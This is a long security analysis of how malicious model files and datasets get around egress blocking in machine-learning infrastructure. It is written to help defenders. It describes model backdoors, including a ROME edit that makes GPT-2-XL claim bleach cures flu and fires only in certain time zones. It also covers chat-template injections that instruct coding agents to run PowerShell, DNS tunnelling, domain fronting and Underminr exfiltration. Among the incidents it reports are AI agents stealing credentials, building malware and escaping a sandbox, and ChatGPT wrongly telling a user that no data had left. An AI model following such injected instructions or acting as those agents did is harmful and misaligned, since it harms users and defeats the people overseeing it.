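The first made GPT-2-XL, a language model, give dangerous medical advice. The team used a modified version of ROME, a published method for editing single facts in a model, to compute a small change to the weights. The change made the model say that drinking bleach cures the flu and left its other knowledge intact. Such a change can add less than 0.1% to the file size. The payload checked the machine's time zone before making the change, so an attacker could restrict the attack to one region, and a tester elsewhere would find a normal model.

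The second demonstration attacked an application that summarises web pages. The payload replaced the function that produces the model's output with a version that added malicious links to the summaries. Users who trusted the application might click the links.

Neither attack opens an outbound connection from the model's machine. Users send requests and the model answers them, as in normal use. A firewall that refuses new outgoing connections still lets these answers through, because the users opened the connections. The harm falls on the users, whose own machines might not block outbound traffic.

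The third demonstration is a more direct challenge, because it steals data, the harm that an egress block should be best at preventing. It works in three steps:

1. The payload replaces the function that runs the model with one that also records what users submit.
2. The attacker waits for data to build up, then uses the application like any other customer and submits a document that contains a secret trigger word.
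3. The model returns the recorded data in its answer.

Even SageMaker's network isolation would not prevent this if outsiders could send requests to the model, since the container would still have to respond. Trail of Bits conclude that firewalls and data loss prevention tools, which look for sensitive data leaving a network, cannot stop the attack. That may be slightly too strong, because a filter on the model's answers might detect a long passage from someone else's document, although the payload could disguise the text.

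The attacker also needs access to the application to carry out the theft, so an internal tool that only a few employees can use is much safer than a public one. If the payload keeps its records in memory, a restart would erase them. If a busy service runs many copies of the model, the attacker would get only what one copy had recorded. Trail of Bits present all three attacks as proofs of concept and don't describe any real victims.

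Read-only storage offers no protection here, because the payload doesn't need to change any files. Backups help only if they include a clean version of the model. Trail of Bits point out that the harmful pickle need not be a model, since it can corrupt a trusted model that the same program has loaded. Loading files from different sources in separate processes prevents this, but it doesn't protect people who use the model that came with the payload.

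The main way to protect those users is to avoid the payload, and Trail of Bits recommends using models from trusted organisations and file formats such as safetensors. The operator can also limit who may query the model and remove links and scripts from its answers. The illustrative calculation of residual loss left out harm to a model's users. For a public chatbot, this harm could be one of the larger losses, and blocking outbound traffic would prevent very little of it.

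### Moving to other internal machines

Lateral movement needs a connection, but that connection may stay inside the organisation's network. A payload typically searches the first machine for credentials, uses them to log in to a second machine and repeats the search there. A firewall at the edge of the network, where many organisations enforce their outbound rules, has no effect on this traffic.

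Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes such a case from July 2026, though the malicious code came in a dataset rather than a model. The code ran on a machine that processes data for the site. The intruder, which Fortune (2026) identifies as OpenAI's models, then collected cloud and cluster credentials and moved into several internal clusters. A strict outbound block might have interrupted the attack, because the intruder also received commands through public internet services, but rules on internet traffic alone would not have closed the routes between the clusters.

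The usual defense is segmentation, which divides an internal network into parts and restricts the connections between them. A machine that loads downloaded models might be allowed to connect to only one storage server. This counts as egress blocking if the rule restricts outbound connections from the loading machine, even when the destination is on the same internal network. If the destination machine refuses the connection instead, that is a restriction on inbound traffic.

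A payload that gains administrator rights may be able to turn off a firewall that runs on the same machine, but it cannot as easily change a rule on the destination machine or one that the cloud provider enforces from outside. An organisation that relies on outbound rules to contain a compromised machine should therefore enforce those rules outside that machine.

Removing credentials is a separate measure from segmentation, and it limits what a payload can do on the machines it can still contact. The payload can still attack an internal service that accepts requests from any neighbour or has a known flaw, but it has no credentials to steal that would give it access to a properly protected service. SageMaker's isolation also removes credentials, but this is separate from its egress blocking.

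The illustrative calculation shows how much the definition matters. In that example, the block prevented 30% of the loss from internal spread and left 41.5% of the total expected loss. Suppose that outbound rules between internal machines raise the 30% to 80%. The loss from internal spread falls from 10.5% to 3.0%, and the total becomes

*6.0% + 25.0% + 3.0% = 34.0%*

The remaining loss is still above the 25% that the imagined organisation accepts, even when the segmentation counts as part of the block. Most of it comes from local damage, which no network rule reduces. Backups that prevent 80% of that damage would reduce the total to 14.0%.

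Complete segmentation is also hard, because machines that share a training job have to exchange data. A team can put each job in its own segment, which at least keeps the payload away from other jobs and the rest of the organisation.

### Harmful commands in the model's replies

Attackers can also use the model's answers to get a harmful command onto a machine that the block doesn't cover. Düzgün (2026) reported two such campaigns for the security site Malspark in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*. On 26 November 2026, Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts. The models had 2,428 downloads by the following day.

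The "victims" in the title are downloads, and Düzgün acknowledges that fewer people may have been affected. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), a German follow-up, notes that nobody knows how many machines the malware infected. By 29 November, Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories. A copy of one harmful file was still available from Ollama, another source of models for local use, where it had been downloaded 173 times.

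All five models used their chat templates differently from the attacks on llama-cpp-python and SGLang, whose templates ran code on the machine that rendered them. The five models' templates only added text to the conversation. This is a template's normal job, so a restricted rendering environment did not prevent it. The model treated the added text as an instruction, and the user never saw it in the chat window.

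An account named Mir2k published two of the models, which accounted for 1,946 of the downloads. Each file contained a Windows trojan (a program that gives an attacker control of the computer) after the model's weights. Programs such as llama.cpp read only the parts of a GGUF file that its header lists, so they skipped the trojan and the model worked normally. The attacker uploaded the files with clean templates on 22 and 24 November, then replaced the templates on 26 November. People who downloaded the models before the replacement had the trojan on their disks but nothing to activate it.

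The new template contained an instruction for the model to begin every answer with a one-line PowerShell command. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), when a user ran the command, it searched their Windows profile for the largest GGUF file, copied the trojan from the end of that file, and launched it. Loading the model or chatting with it was not enough to infect the machine.

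The second account, timdedid, published three identical copies of a small Qwen3 model, which together had the other 482 downloads. When the user's latest message contained the words "What is", their template inserted a false system directive for coding agents, which are programs that let a model carry out tasks on a computer. The directive was to download a script from a hacked WordPress site and run it in a hidden window. The attack worked only if the model followed the directive and the agent had permission to run PowerShell. Düzgün could not recover the script, so nobody has reported what it did.

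| Step | Where it happens | Outbound connection needed? |
|---|---|---|
| The template adds the hidden instruction | On the model's machine | No |
| Mir2k: the user runs the command and the trojan starts | On the user's machine, which must also hold the model file | No |
| Mir2k: the trojan receives orders | On the same machine | Yes |
| timdedid: the agent downloads the script | On the agent's machine | Yes |
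| timdedid: the script runs | On the agent's machine | Unknown |

Suppose a company runs one of these models on a server with no outbound access, and employees use it from their own computers. Blocking the server's traffic would not stop the timdedid attack, because the instruction reaches the agent as part of the model's answer and the agent makes the download from the employee's computer. The Mir2k attack would probably fail, but only because the model file is on the server and the command looks for it on the employee's computer. An attacker could avoid this problem by having the model print a command that downloads the trojan instead.

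The Mir2k attack is suited to targeting people who run a model on their own computer. A block that covers only the model program, or the container it runs in, would not apply to PowerShell. Blocking outbound traffic from the whole computer would be much more effective. ThreatRoundup describes a trojan that uses Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from and where it goes, to receive commands and to mine the cryptocurrency Monero when the machine is idle. Without a connection, the trojan could not receive commands or send anything to its operator.

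The trojan would still be on the computer. It restarts every ten minutes and marks its process as critical, so ending it crashes Windows. It can also record keystrokes and read saved browser passwords, except those protected by Chrome's newer encryption. If the block exists only on the office network, the trojan can connect out when an employee takes the laptop home.

These campaigns are therefore only partial evidence against the first premise. The trojan could arrive and start without an outbound connection, but its operator needed one to profit from it, and the timdedid attack needed one to fetch its script. The same method could also deliver a command that deletes files, which would need no outbound connection from any machine. The campaigns are stronger evidence that the block has to cover every machine that acts on the model's output, as well as the machine that runs the model.

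An outbound rule on the agent's machine is still egress blocking, and an allowlist there would normally block an unfamiliar WordPress site. Other precautions don't depend on blocking traffic. ThreatRoundup advises running agents in a disposable virtual machine that contains none of the user's real accounts, which limits what a harmful command can steal or destroy. It also recommends that teams give the model a chat template they have reviewed themselves instead of the one in the file, so that the hidden instruction never reaches the model.

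## Leaks through traffic the rules allow

The argument's second premise is that the rules stop the connections that matter. An allowlist does this well when the attacker uses a server that nobody else needs, as in the Axios and LiteLLM attacks, but much less well when the attacker can collect the data from a service the team permits.

According to Microsoft's *Azure Machine Learning data exfiltration prevention*, an attacker can use a connection to a service for exfiltration only if they have write access to it. Microsoft therefore considers its login service and container registry safe, but sees a risk in its storage service, where anyone can open an account. A public model hub poses the same risk because anyone can open an account there too.

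### Stolen files on Hugging Face

A team that downloads models from Hugging Face has to permit huggingface.co, and uploads go through the same domain. The victim doesn't need an account there, because the attacker can supply a write token, which works like a password for programs. PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026) warns that the same risk exists with any service that accepts uploads from account holders.

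The GitHub route in the Trivy attack relied on a token found on the machine, so removing the credentials stored there would have closed it. Removing credentials does not stop a payload that comes with its own token.

In 2026 JFrog described two campaigns that used Hugging Face in this way. An allowlist that included Hugging Face would probably have prevented the file theft in the first campaign but would not have affected the second.

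The first campaign spread through js-logger-pack, a package on npm. Satou (2026), in *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend*, found that the package contained a plausible, harmless logging tool, and that the attack came from a script that npm ran during installation. It worked as follows:

1. The script downloaded a program from a public Hugging Face repository, choosing the file that matched the victim's operating system.
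2. The program arranged to restart with the computer, began recording keystrokes and the clipboard, and connected to a command server at a fixed numeric address.
3. When the operator wanted a file or folder, the server sent its location, a Hugging Face username and a write token.
4. The program compressed the files and uploaded them to a private Hugging Face dataset.
5. It reported the finished upload to the command server.

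The command server therefore never had to store the stolen files. Private datasets also hide the files from outsiders, unlike the public repositories used in the Trivy attack.

An allowlist that included npm and Hugging Face would have permitted the first step, so the program would have started. But the allowlist would have blocked the connection to the command server, which used a numeric address and port 8010. Without that connection, the program would not have received a token or an order to upload anything. The keystroke recorder would still have been on the victim's machine, but the recordings and files would have stayed there.

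The attacker could have got around this quite easily, because the program regularly checked the same Hugging Face repository for a newer version and installed whatever it found without verifying a signature. The attacker could have published a version with a token and a list of files built in, and machines behind the allowlist would have installed it. The program also kept a record of unfinished uploads and resumed them, so a team that blocked the command server after an infection might not have stopped an upload the attacker had already ordered.

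The second campaign needed no command server. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises JFrog's findings. On 24 November 2026, a new account published a fake model named llama-3.2-1b-tuned. The model's payload could start from Python files in the repository, from a pickle, or from the chat template if the server rendered templates without restrictions.

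The payload collected the container's environment variables, where many services keep passwords and keys. It also looked for a Kubernetes access token and gathered details of the machine and its graphics processors. It then used a write token in its code to save the results as a new file in the attacker's Hugging Face repository, so Hugging Face was the only outside service it had to contact.

JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent called ARTEX, running on GPT-5.4, had built and uploaded the model. The method worked at least once. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the payload ran on the agent's own machine, apparently as a test, and sent the agent's OpenAI key and database password to Hugging Face. Nobody has identified the person who directed the agent.

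Five hours later, the same account published a second fake model under a new name. Its payload looked for folders of stored models, Hugging Face's download cache and the settings of several databases, so the attacker was probably targeting a particular model-serving platform. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the campaign's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign that a real victim's machine had sent anything back.

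| | js-logger-pack, April 2026 | Fake models, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the malicious program | npm, then Hugging Face | Hugging Face |
| Source of the orders | Command server at a numeric address | The payload itself |
| Source of the write token | Command server | The payload itself |
| Destination of the stolen data | Private dataset on Hugging Face | Repository on Hugging Face |
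| Effect of an allowlist that includes the hub | No order arrives, so no files leave | None |

The November campaign is clear evidence that the premise can fail, because every connection in the attack goes to a domain that the team has to permit, but it is weak evidence of how often this happens. All nine reverse shells in the tracing study of 12,973 models, as well as the fake Qwen2 model, connected to addresses that an allowlist would normally block.

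An attacker needs only a free account and a few extra lines of code to switch to permitted services, so the share of thefts that go through these services could grow quickly. If those thefts caused a third of the total loss from theft, the block in the illustrative calculation would prevent 60% of that total instead of 90%.

### Keeping the hub off the list

The most reliable remedy is to turn on network isolation after downloading the model and before loading it. The November payload would still have collected the credentials, but it could not have sent them anywhere.

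This order of work doesn't suit a platform that fetches a new model whenever a customer asks for one. Such a platform can use an internal mirror, which is the organisation's own copy of the outside repositories or a proxy for them. The loading machines can contact only the mirror, which is the only machine that contacts Hugging Face. The mirror must refuse write requests, or a payload could upload data through it to Hugging Face.

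A mirror is also software with its own flaws, and every machine that loads models can connect to it. Techzine reports that in July 2026 an AI agent escaped its sandbox by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, which organisations use to manage packages and models. The mirror therefore needs strict outbound rules too.

A third option is to allow downloads from the hub but block uploads, which requires the firewall to read requests inside the encrypted connection.

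### Other services where anyone can publish

Other entries on a typical allowlist are risky too, besides Hugging Face. PromptArmor wrote its advice for coding agents, which an attacker can make send data out by hiding instructions in a web page or file. A payload can exploit the same weaknesses more easily because it doesn't have to manipulate a model first.

PromptArmor's examples include npm, where anyone with a free account could publish a package containing stolen data. GitHub accepts uploads to public repositories, and an attacker can also use files there to send commands to a compromised machine. A build machine usually needs both services, although here too a mirror can replace the package registry.

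A team might allow access to docs.google.com so that staff can open shared documents, but the same domain hosts Google Forms. Malicious code can submit data as an answer to an attacker's form by requesting a web address that contains the data. This looks like an ordinary request for a page, so even a rule that blocks uploads might allow it.

This last example also shows a gap in Microsoft's test. The attacker needs some way to read what the victim's machine sends, and write access to the destination is the most common way but not the only one. PromptArmor therefore also asks whether a service gives each customer a web address and lets them monitor its visitors. A payload could put stolen data into a request to such an address, and the attacker would find it in the visitor log.

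### Cloud storage

Training jobs often read their data from a cloud storage service and save their results there. These services give each customer a separate account, but the accounts share domains and network addresses.

Teams often permit too many domain names. Someone who needs one storage folder on Amazon might permit `*.amazonaws.com`, where the asterisk stands for any name. An attacker can then open an Amazon account, create a folder and receive data at a name that fits the pattern. PromptArmor recommends listing the exact name instead.

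Allowing only exact domain names doesn't always prevent leaks. E2B warns that with storage services and other shared infrastructure, allowing one name can also give access to other customers' data stores behind the same servers. Amazon's storage service, for instance, also accepts requests that put the customer's name in the path, after the domain, so a firewall that checks only the domain can't distinguish the team's folder from an attacker's.

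Rules that allow traffic by address have the same problem on a larger scale. Machines in Azure Machine Learning need to connect to Microsoft's storage service, and the standard rule allows connections to storage across a whole region. Microsoft acknowledges that a malicious user could create their own storage account and save the organisation's data in it. A payload could also send data to an account the attacker had set up.

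Microsoft's remedy is a service endpoint policy, which limits storage traffic to accounts that the customer names. The customer sets it up in three steps:

1. The customer creates a policy that names the storage account the team uses. It also includes a ready-made entry for the accounts that Microsoft itself runs, because the machines need those to start.
2. The customer turns on the storage endpoint for the part of the network that contains the training machines.
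3. The customer applies the policy to that part of the network.

The regional rule stays in place, but the policy blocks traffic to any account it doesn't list. This is a stronger control than a domain rule because the cloud provider knows which account a request is for. The customer has to update the policy whenever the job needs another account.

The policy still allows traffic to the named accounts. If a payload can write to the team's own storage and the attacker can read from it, data can leave that way without breaking any rule. The attacker could have read access if the team had made a folder public, or if the attacker had stolen the account's key from somewhere else. The policy also covers only storage, so it does not affect uploads to Hugging Face.

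SageMaker's network isolation avoids most of these difficulties because the container never contacts the storage service.

### Command servers behind a shared network

Many websites use a content delivery network, a company whose servers receive visitors' requests and pass them on to the site. Cloudflare is one of the largest. Visitors connect to Cloudflare's addresses, so the real server's address stays hidden, which is useful to attackers as well as legitimate businesses.

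Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned* describes harmful models from a single Hugging Face account whose payloads used different network routes. Two of the files fetched a script from a server at a numeric IP address. A third fetched its backdoor, a program of about 2.8 megabytes, from the Hugging Face repository that held the model. The backdoor then contacted its command server through Cloudflare Tunnel, using a hostname ending in trycloudflare.com.

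An allowlist of domain names would have blocked the numeric address, so the first two files could not have fetched their script. It would have allowed the third file's download because it came from the hub. The backdoor would then have started, but the allowlist would have blocked its connection to the command server unless someone had allowed names under trycloudflare.com. The backdoor was built with VShell, a tool for running commands and transferring files remotely, so it would have been of little use to the attacker without that connection.

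Address rules are much less useful here. If the team needs any site behind Cloudflare, it has to allow some of Cloudflare's addresses, and the command server may be reachable through the same ones. Blocking all of Cloudflare's addresses would cut off many ordinary websites. A blocklist of known bad addresses fails for the same reason.

The Rapid7 case therefore supports the premise if the team filters by name and lists only the names it needs. Combining name rules with address rules can undo this protection. In Vercel's firewall, domain rules do not narrow the address ranges that a customer has permitted, so code can connect directly to any address in those ranges without the firewall checking the server name.

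### Connections that reach a different site

Filtering by name works only if a connection reaches the site whose name the firewall checked. On a shared network it may reach a different one, because one server handles many sites and selects which to deliver after the connection opens.

To make an ordinary encrypted web request, a program looks up the site's name, sends it in the TLS handshake, and sends it again in the Host header, which is inside the encrypted request. The program doesn't have to use the same name each time.

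The older trick is to name a permitted site in the TLS handshake and a different one in the HTTP Host header. MITRE's *Proxy* calls this domain fronting. It also describes a variant that leaves the name out of the handshake, which may work if the network compares the two names but ignores a blank one. A strict allowlist blocks that variant because there is no name to match.

In May 2026, the security company ADAMnetworks presented a second trick, called Underminr. According to SecurityWeek's *‘Underminr’ Vulnerability Lets Attackers Hide Malicious Connections Behind Trusted Domains*, it also works on networks with measures against domain fronting. The program looks up the address of a permitted site on a shared network, then connects to that address but names the attacker's site in both the handshake and the Host header. Because the two names match, the shared network accepts the connection.

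| Where the name appears | Ordinary connection | Domain fronting | Underminr |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name lookup | Permitted site | Permitted site | Permitted site |
| TLS handshake | Permitted site | Permitted site | Attacker's site |
| Host header, inside the encryption | Permitted site | Attacker's site | Attacker's site |
| Site that answers | Permitted site | Attacker's site | Attacker's site |

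Underminr defeats a filter that checks only the DNS lookup. It also defeats a stricter filter that lets a machine connect only to addresses supplied by an approved DNS server, because the address in an Underminr attack does come from an approved lookup. The stricter filter would stop the fake Qwen2 model's connection, which goes to a numeric address without a lookup. DNS-OARC's *The Underminr* (2026), the discoverers' slides, lists Microsoft's Zero Trust DNS, a filter of the stricter kind, as vulnerable.

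Checking the name in the TLS handshake against the allowlist stops Underminr, because the attacker's name is visible there. Encrypted Client Hello, a newer TLS feature, hides that name, so the discoverers recommend both making this check and removing the data that programs need for Encrypted Client Hello from DNS replies.

SecurityWeek reports that about 88 million domains are potentially affected and that attackers are already using the technique. The figure counts domains on shared networks, so it is a poor measure of the risk to a particular team. The technique works against a team only if the attacker has a site on the same shared network as one of the team's permitted domains and the team filters on lookups alone.

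Domain fronting is harder to stop because the attacker's domain name appears only in the encrypted part of the request. SecurityWeek calls the problem mitigated, but a team can't be sure of that without knowing how the network behind each permitted domain handles such requests.

Vercel suggests two remedies. One is to permit only narrow, single-purpose domain names on infrastructure that hosts nobody else's sites. This costs nothing to run, but a team can't choose where a model hub or package registry hosts its site. The other is to have the firewall decrypt each request and overwrite the Host header with the permitted name, so that the request goes to the site the team intended. But if that site accepts uploads from strangers, malicious code can still upload stolen data there.

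### Firewalls that decide after the data has started to flow

Some firewalls classify a connection by the application that seems to be using it, such as web browsing or file sharing, rather than by its port. They have to inspect some traffic before they can classify the connection. *Application Control Bypass for Data Exfiltration* (Mertens, 2026) describes a test of a company's network in which the firewall cut off a transfer to an outside server only after about five kilobytes had got through.

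Losing five kilobytes is serious if the attacker wants a password rather than a database. The secret part of an Amazon access key is 40 characters long, so more than a hundred such secrets would fit. The rule in Mertens' test left the port open to the whole internet. The remedy is to restrict destinations first and use the application check only on connections to permitted servers.

E2B's firewall also accepts a connection before deciding whether to permit it, so a blocked connection may seem to open from inside the sandbox. The firewall passes nothing on to the forbidden destination, but a team testing its rules could wrongly conclude that the block has failed. E2B therefore advises checking for a reply from the outside server.

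### Name lookups

A name lookup can itself send data, because it is a message that can reach a server an attacker controls. Lookups are easy to overlook because they seem only to prepare for sending data.

Suppose the attacker owns the domain example.net and runs the DNS server that handles queries for it. The payload encodes a piece of stolen data as letters and digits, puts it in front of the domain and looks up the resulting name. The local DNS server has no record of this name, so it passes on the query, which eventually reaches the attacker's server. The attacker reads the data from the name. The reply can carry a short command back to the payload, which never contacts the attacker's server directly.

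The capacity is small. A name can have at most 253 characters, of which perhaps 200 are available for data. DNS ignores the difference between capital and small letters, so a common encoding uses 32 symbols, each worth five bits. One lookup then carries

*200 × 5 ÷ 8 = 125 bytes*

That is enough for an access key, but a one-gigabyte file of model weights would take eight million lookups. An open DNS route is therefore a serious threat to credentials and a much smaller one to large datasets.

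Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) demonstrated the problem in the container where ChatGPT runs Python code. OpenAI designed the container to have no internet access. Direct connections to outside servers were blocked, but domain name lookups still worked. The attack started with a prompt that a user might copy from a website, or with instructions inside a GPT, a customised version of ChatGPT that other people can use. It did not involve a harmful model file.

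In the main demonstration, the team built a GPT that acted as a personal doctor. A user uploaded laboratory results containing the patient's name and described symptoms. The patient's identity and the model's medical assessment then reached the team's server without any warning to the user. When the user asked whether the data had been sent anywhere, ChatGPT answered that it had not. The team also used the replies to send commands into the container, which gave them a remote shell.

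OpenAI had already found the underlying problem itself and finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026. The Hacker News (2026) reports no evidence that anyone exploited it maliciously. The case is still strong evidence that blocking outbound traffic can leave gaps, because a large AI company had tried to cut this environment off from the internet and had left a route open. A payload in a model file could use the same route on any machine with the same gap.

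Products for running untrusted code can leave this gap open too. Vercel's firewall leaves DNS lookups unrestricted when a customer permits only address ranges, even if every range belongs to a private network. A customer who permits only private ranges might reasonably believe that the machine cannot reach the internet.

E2B's domain rules also have a gap, because by default they allow traffic to a public DNS server that will look up any name. Adding that server's address to the deny list does not remove this permission, so the customer has to change a separate setting.

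The usual remedy is a filtering resolver, a DNS server that answers only for names on the allowlist. The firewall must also block every other DNS server, or the payload will use one of those instead. Vercel's domain rules restrict lookups this way, and E2B's customers can specify their own DNS server. Lookups under a permitted domain still leave the network, but they go to that domain's DNS servers, where an attacker normally can't read them.

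Some resolvers instead answer for all names except those that look suspicious, which is a considerably weaker control. Akamai considers fast exfiltration through lookups relatively easy to detect, because requests become longer, more frequent and concentrated on a few domains. Slow exfiltration causes no such increase. At 125 bytes per lookup, one lookup an hour would carry 3,000 bytes a day, enough for many passwords.

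Blocking DNS lookups altogether closes this route. Vercel does this in its strictest mode. E2B lets a customer permit no DNS server and still use an allowlist. The customer lists the permitted names in a file on the machine, pairing each with any public address, and E2B's firewall directs each web request by its name. This takes some work to set up, and it suits a machine that contacts a few fixed sites better than one whose destinations change.

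### Which routes each block closes

The table applies each grade of block to a machine that must use Hugging Face and a cloud storage account while the payload is running, so every column except the last permits both. The address allowlist includes the address ranges of the shared networks these services use. The domain allowlist checks the name in the TLS handshake without decrypting the request.

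| Route out | Address allowlist | Filter on name lookups only | Domain allowlist | Network isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's server at a numeric address | Closed, unless the address is in a permitted range | Open | Closed | Closed |
| Command server behind Cloudflare Tunnel | Open if Cloudflare's addresses are permitted | Closed | Closed | Closed |
| Upload to Hugging Face | Open | Open | Open | Closed |
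| Attacker's account at the same storage service | Open without a policy that names accounts | Open if the rule covers a shared domain | Open if the rule covers a shared domain | Closed |
| Domain fronting | Open if the shared network accepts it | Open if the shared network accepts it | Open if the shared network accepts it | Closed |
| Underminr | Open | Open | Closed if the handshake shows the real name | Closed |
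| Data hidden in name lookups | Open on Vercel | Closed for unlisted names | Closed on Vercel, open by default on E2B | Closed only if it blocks DNS too |

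## What cutting outbound access costs data-science teams

The argument's third premise is that the workload can run with the rules in place. This is probably true of a finished model that answers requests, since its weights and software are already on the machine. It is less likely to be true for teams that choose and adapt models, because they keep trying new packages, datasets and models that they can't list in advance. CISA cautions that some agencies may find a complete block infeasible, and many of these teams probably would as well.

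### What each kind of work needs

A data scientist usually does exploratory work in a notebook, an interactive document that runs code piece by piece and shows the results. A training job runs a fixed program unattended. An inference server keeps a trained model in memory and answers requests. The table shows when each typically needs an outbound connection.

| What crosses the network | Notebook | Training job | Inference server |
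|---|---|---|---|
| Models from a hub | At any time | Before the start | Before the start |
| Packages and source code | At any time | Before the start | Before the start |
| Datasets | At any time | Before the start | Rarely |
| Experiment logs or monitoring data | During each experiment | Throughout the run | Throughout the service |
| Licence checks | Whenever licensed software starts | Whenever licensed software starts | Rarely |
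| Cloud storage | At any time | At the start for data, later for results | At the start, for the model |

Blocking outbound traffic after downloads finish works well for training jobs and inference servers, although training jobs still have to send out logs and results while they run. Under network isolation, SageMaker's own processes transfer these, and some tracking tools, such as Weights & Biases, can write logs to disk for later upload from another machine. Notebooks have no clear point at which downloads are finished, because users decide what to download next after seeing the last result.

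Microsoft's *Configure inbound and outbound network traffic*, a guide for Azure Machine Learning, shows how an allowlist can grow. It lists addresses for container images and for two sources of Python packages, Anaconda and PyPI. Microsoft cautions that these are only the most common hosts, so a team that uses GitHub, for example, has to identify the hosts it needs there itself. Customers must also add separate rules if they use Hugging Face models or connect the code editor Visual Studio Code.

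The platform itself needs outbound connections. According to Microsoft's *Network traffic flow when using a secured workspace*, a workspace inside a private network still has to reach some services on the public internet, including the one that creates and manages Azure resources. The web interface uses Microsoft's content delivery network, for which Microsoft recommends permitting two exact domain names instead of the whole network.

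Azure has a mode that blocks all outbound traffic except what the customer approves. According to Microsoft's *Workspace Managed Virtual Network Isolation*, the customer has to add a rule for each connection and prepare every model, package and dataset inside the private environment. Rules based on domain names also cost extra because they run on a separate firewall product.

### What happens when a connection is missing

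Amazon documents a typical failure in SageMaker HyperPod, its service for running clusters of machines for AI work. AWS's *Hugging Face Hub model deployment failures* covers deployments that take their model directly from the hub. If the cluster has no route to Hugging Face, the deployment fails as follows:

1. Kubernetes starts a pod, a group of containers that will run the model.
2. The pod's first container tries to download the model from Hugging Face. The name lookup fails or the connection times out.
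3. The container stops with an error, and Kubernetes tries again after a pause.
4. The attempts keep failing, and Kubernetes reports the state as `CrashLoopBackOff`. The program that should answer requests never starts.

AWS describes this as common in private networks without a NAT gateway, the component that gives private machines a route to the internet. An expired Hugging Face token can produce the same state, so the operator has to read the downloader's log to find the cause.

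The operator can fix the problem by opening a route to Hugging Face's domains. But the fake models of November 2026 sent stolen data to those same domains, so a malicious payload could use the route too. AWS's alternative is to copy the model to Amazon's own storage first and deploy it from there, so the service doesn't need to reach the hub. The copy also helps with later restarts. If a team opened the route only for the first deployment, the service could fail weeks later, when Kubernetes replaced a pod and the new one tried to download the model again.

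In a demonstration for SageMaker Studio, Amazon's notebook service, AWS set up a firewall that allowed access only to kaggle.com, a site for datasets and competitions. An attempt to copy a public GitHub repository hung for five minutes before failing, and an attempt to install a Python package also timed out. Both failures look like a slow network to the user, and the real reason is in the firewall's log.

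Adding a domain to this firewall takes effect immediately, so the delay comes from finding out which domains to add and getting someone to approve them. Installing one package from PyPI requires two domains, pypi.org and pythonhosted.org. The demonstration also adds GitHub's whole domain, which would permit uploads to GitHub as well as downloads.

Some software cannot run under network isolation. According to AWS, the only ready-made SageMaker containers that do not support it are those for reinforcement learning and for Chainer, a deep-learning library whose makers switched to PyTorch in 2019. These exceptions probably affect few teams today, but they are a reason to check older software before promising that a complete block will not disrupt anything.

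### Working from an internal mirror

The usual remedy is an internal mirror of approved models and packages. Adding a model to a reviewed mirror usually takes five steps:

1. **Request.** A data scientist asks for a particular model and explains what it is for.
2. **Review.** Someone checks the publisher, the licence, the file formats and whether the model needs its own Python code. A scanner can examine the files at this point.
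3. **Copy.** A machine with internet access downloads the weights, the configuration and any custom code.
4. **Pin.** The team records the exact version, using the commit hash for a model or the version number and file hash for a package.
5. **Serve.** Internal machines load the pinned copy from the mirror, and the firewall refuses connections to the public hub.

The copying step can miss files that a model needs, because they may be spread across more than one repository. For example, an adapter is a small file of changes to a larger base model and cannot work without it. If nobody copied the base model, the user finds out only when loading fails, and then has to start the request again.

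Loading a model offline requires only a small change to the user's code, such as giving `from_pretrained` the path of a local folder instead of a repository name. Setting the variable `HF_HUB_OFFLINE` makes Hugging Face's software use only files already on the disk. Otherwise, it normally contacts the hub to check for a newer version even when it has a copy.

The firewall rule in the last step needs some care, because otherwise people will keep using the public sites. In December 2025, trumant, an engineer writing about build machines, compared five ways to enforce using a mirror. Of these, filtering name lookups was simple to manage but easy to bypass. Firewall rules based on addresses needed constant maintenance. A managed web proxy was fairly easy to configure but cost money.

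trumant chose a gateway that has an entry for every permitted service, combined with cluster rules that force all traffic through it. The gateway software was already in use, which reduced the cost of adopting it. The cluster rules were necessary because a compromised container could otherwise bypass the gateway. Someone still has to update the entries whenever the team needs a new service.

How much of a package registry to copy internally depends on how sensitive the data is. *Design choices for productive, secure, data-intensive research at scale in the cloud* (Arenas, Atkins and colleagues, 2019) proposes five tiers for research data, from Tier 0 for public information to Tier 4 for the most dangerous data. In Tiers 0 and 1, researchers install packages directly from the internet. In Tier 2 they use a full internal copy of the registry, and in Tier 3 only an approved subset.

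The Alan Turing Institute, where many of these researchers worked, runs an environment along these lines. According to Data Safe Haven's *Using the Secure Research Environment*, Tier 2 users can install any package from PyPI or from CRAN, the main registry for the statistical language R. Tier 3 users can install only packages that someone has already authorised and need a separate procedure to bring in anything else.

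It is practical to mirror a whole package repository, but hardly a hub with millions of models. A model mirror therefore holds either a selected collection or the models users have requested. Meta's *Features and workflows* describes a selected collection, from which researchers can download approved Hugging Face models for tasks such as translation. A proxy that fetches any model on request is much more convenient, but without a review it would also have delivered the fake Qwen2 model.

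The July 2026 incident showed that a mirror can itself be a way out of the protected network. Fortune reports that the maker has since fixed the flaw involved.

### Storage, staff time and stale copies

Storage is probably the smallest of a mirror's costs. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up

*70 billion × 2 bytes = 140 gigabytes*

At an illustrative price of two cents per gigabyte per month, storing a 140-gigabyte model costs $2.80 a month. Storing a thousand models of that size would cost $2,800 a month, less than the salary of one person to review them.

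Staff time is harder to save. RSE TRE Community's *Managing software/package install and licences on secure environments without internet access* (2022), the notes of a workshop for people who run closed research systems, describes some complicated sets of software as a "huge resource cost" for administrators. One site asks users with long projects to assemble the software in a container and import it. This moves the work to the researcher, who accepts the risk of importing the container. Some sites also run their own licence server for the commercial program MATLAB, so that licence checks never leave the network.

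Reviewers can't read all the code they approve. For Tier 3, Arenas and colleagues recommend judging packages by properties that are easy to check, such as how many developers and users they have, whether their source code is available and how often they are updated. These checks would exclude an obscure package with a payload, but they would not have excluded Axios, which had a large community and a long history.

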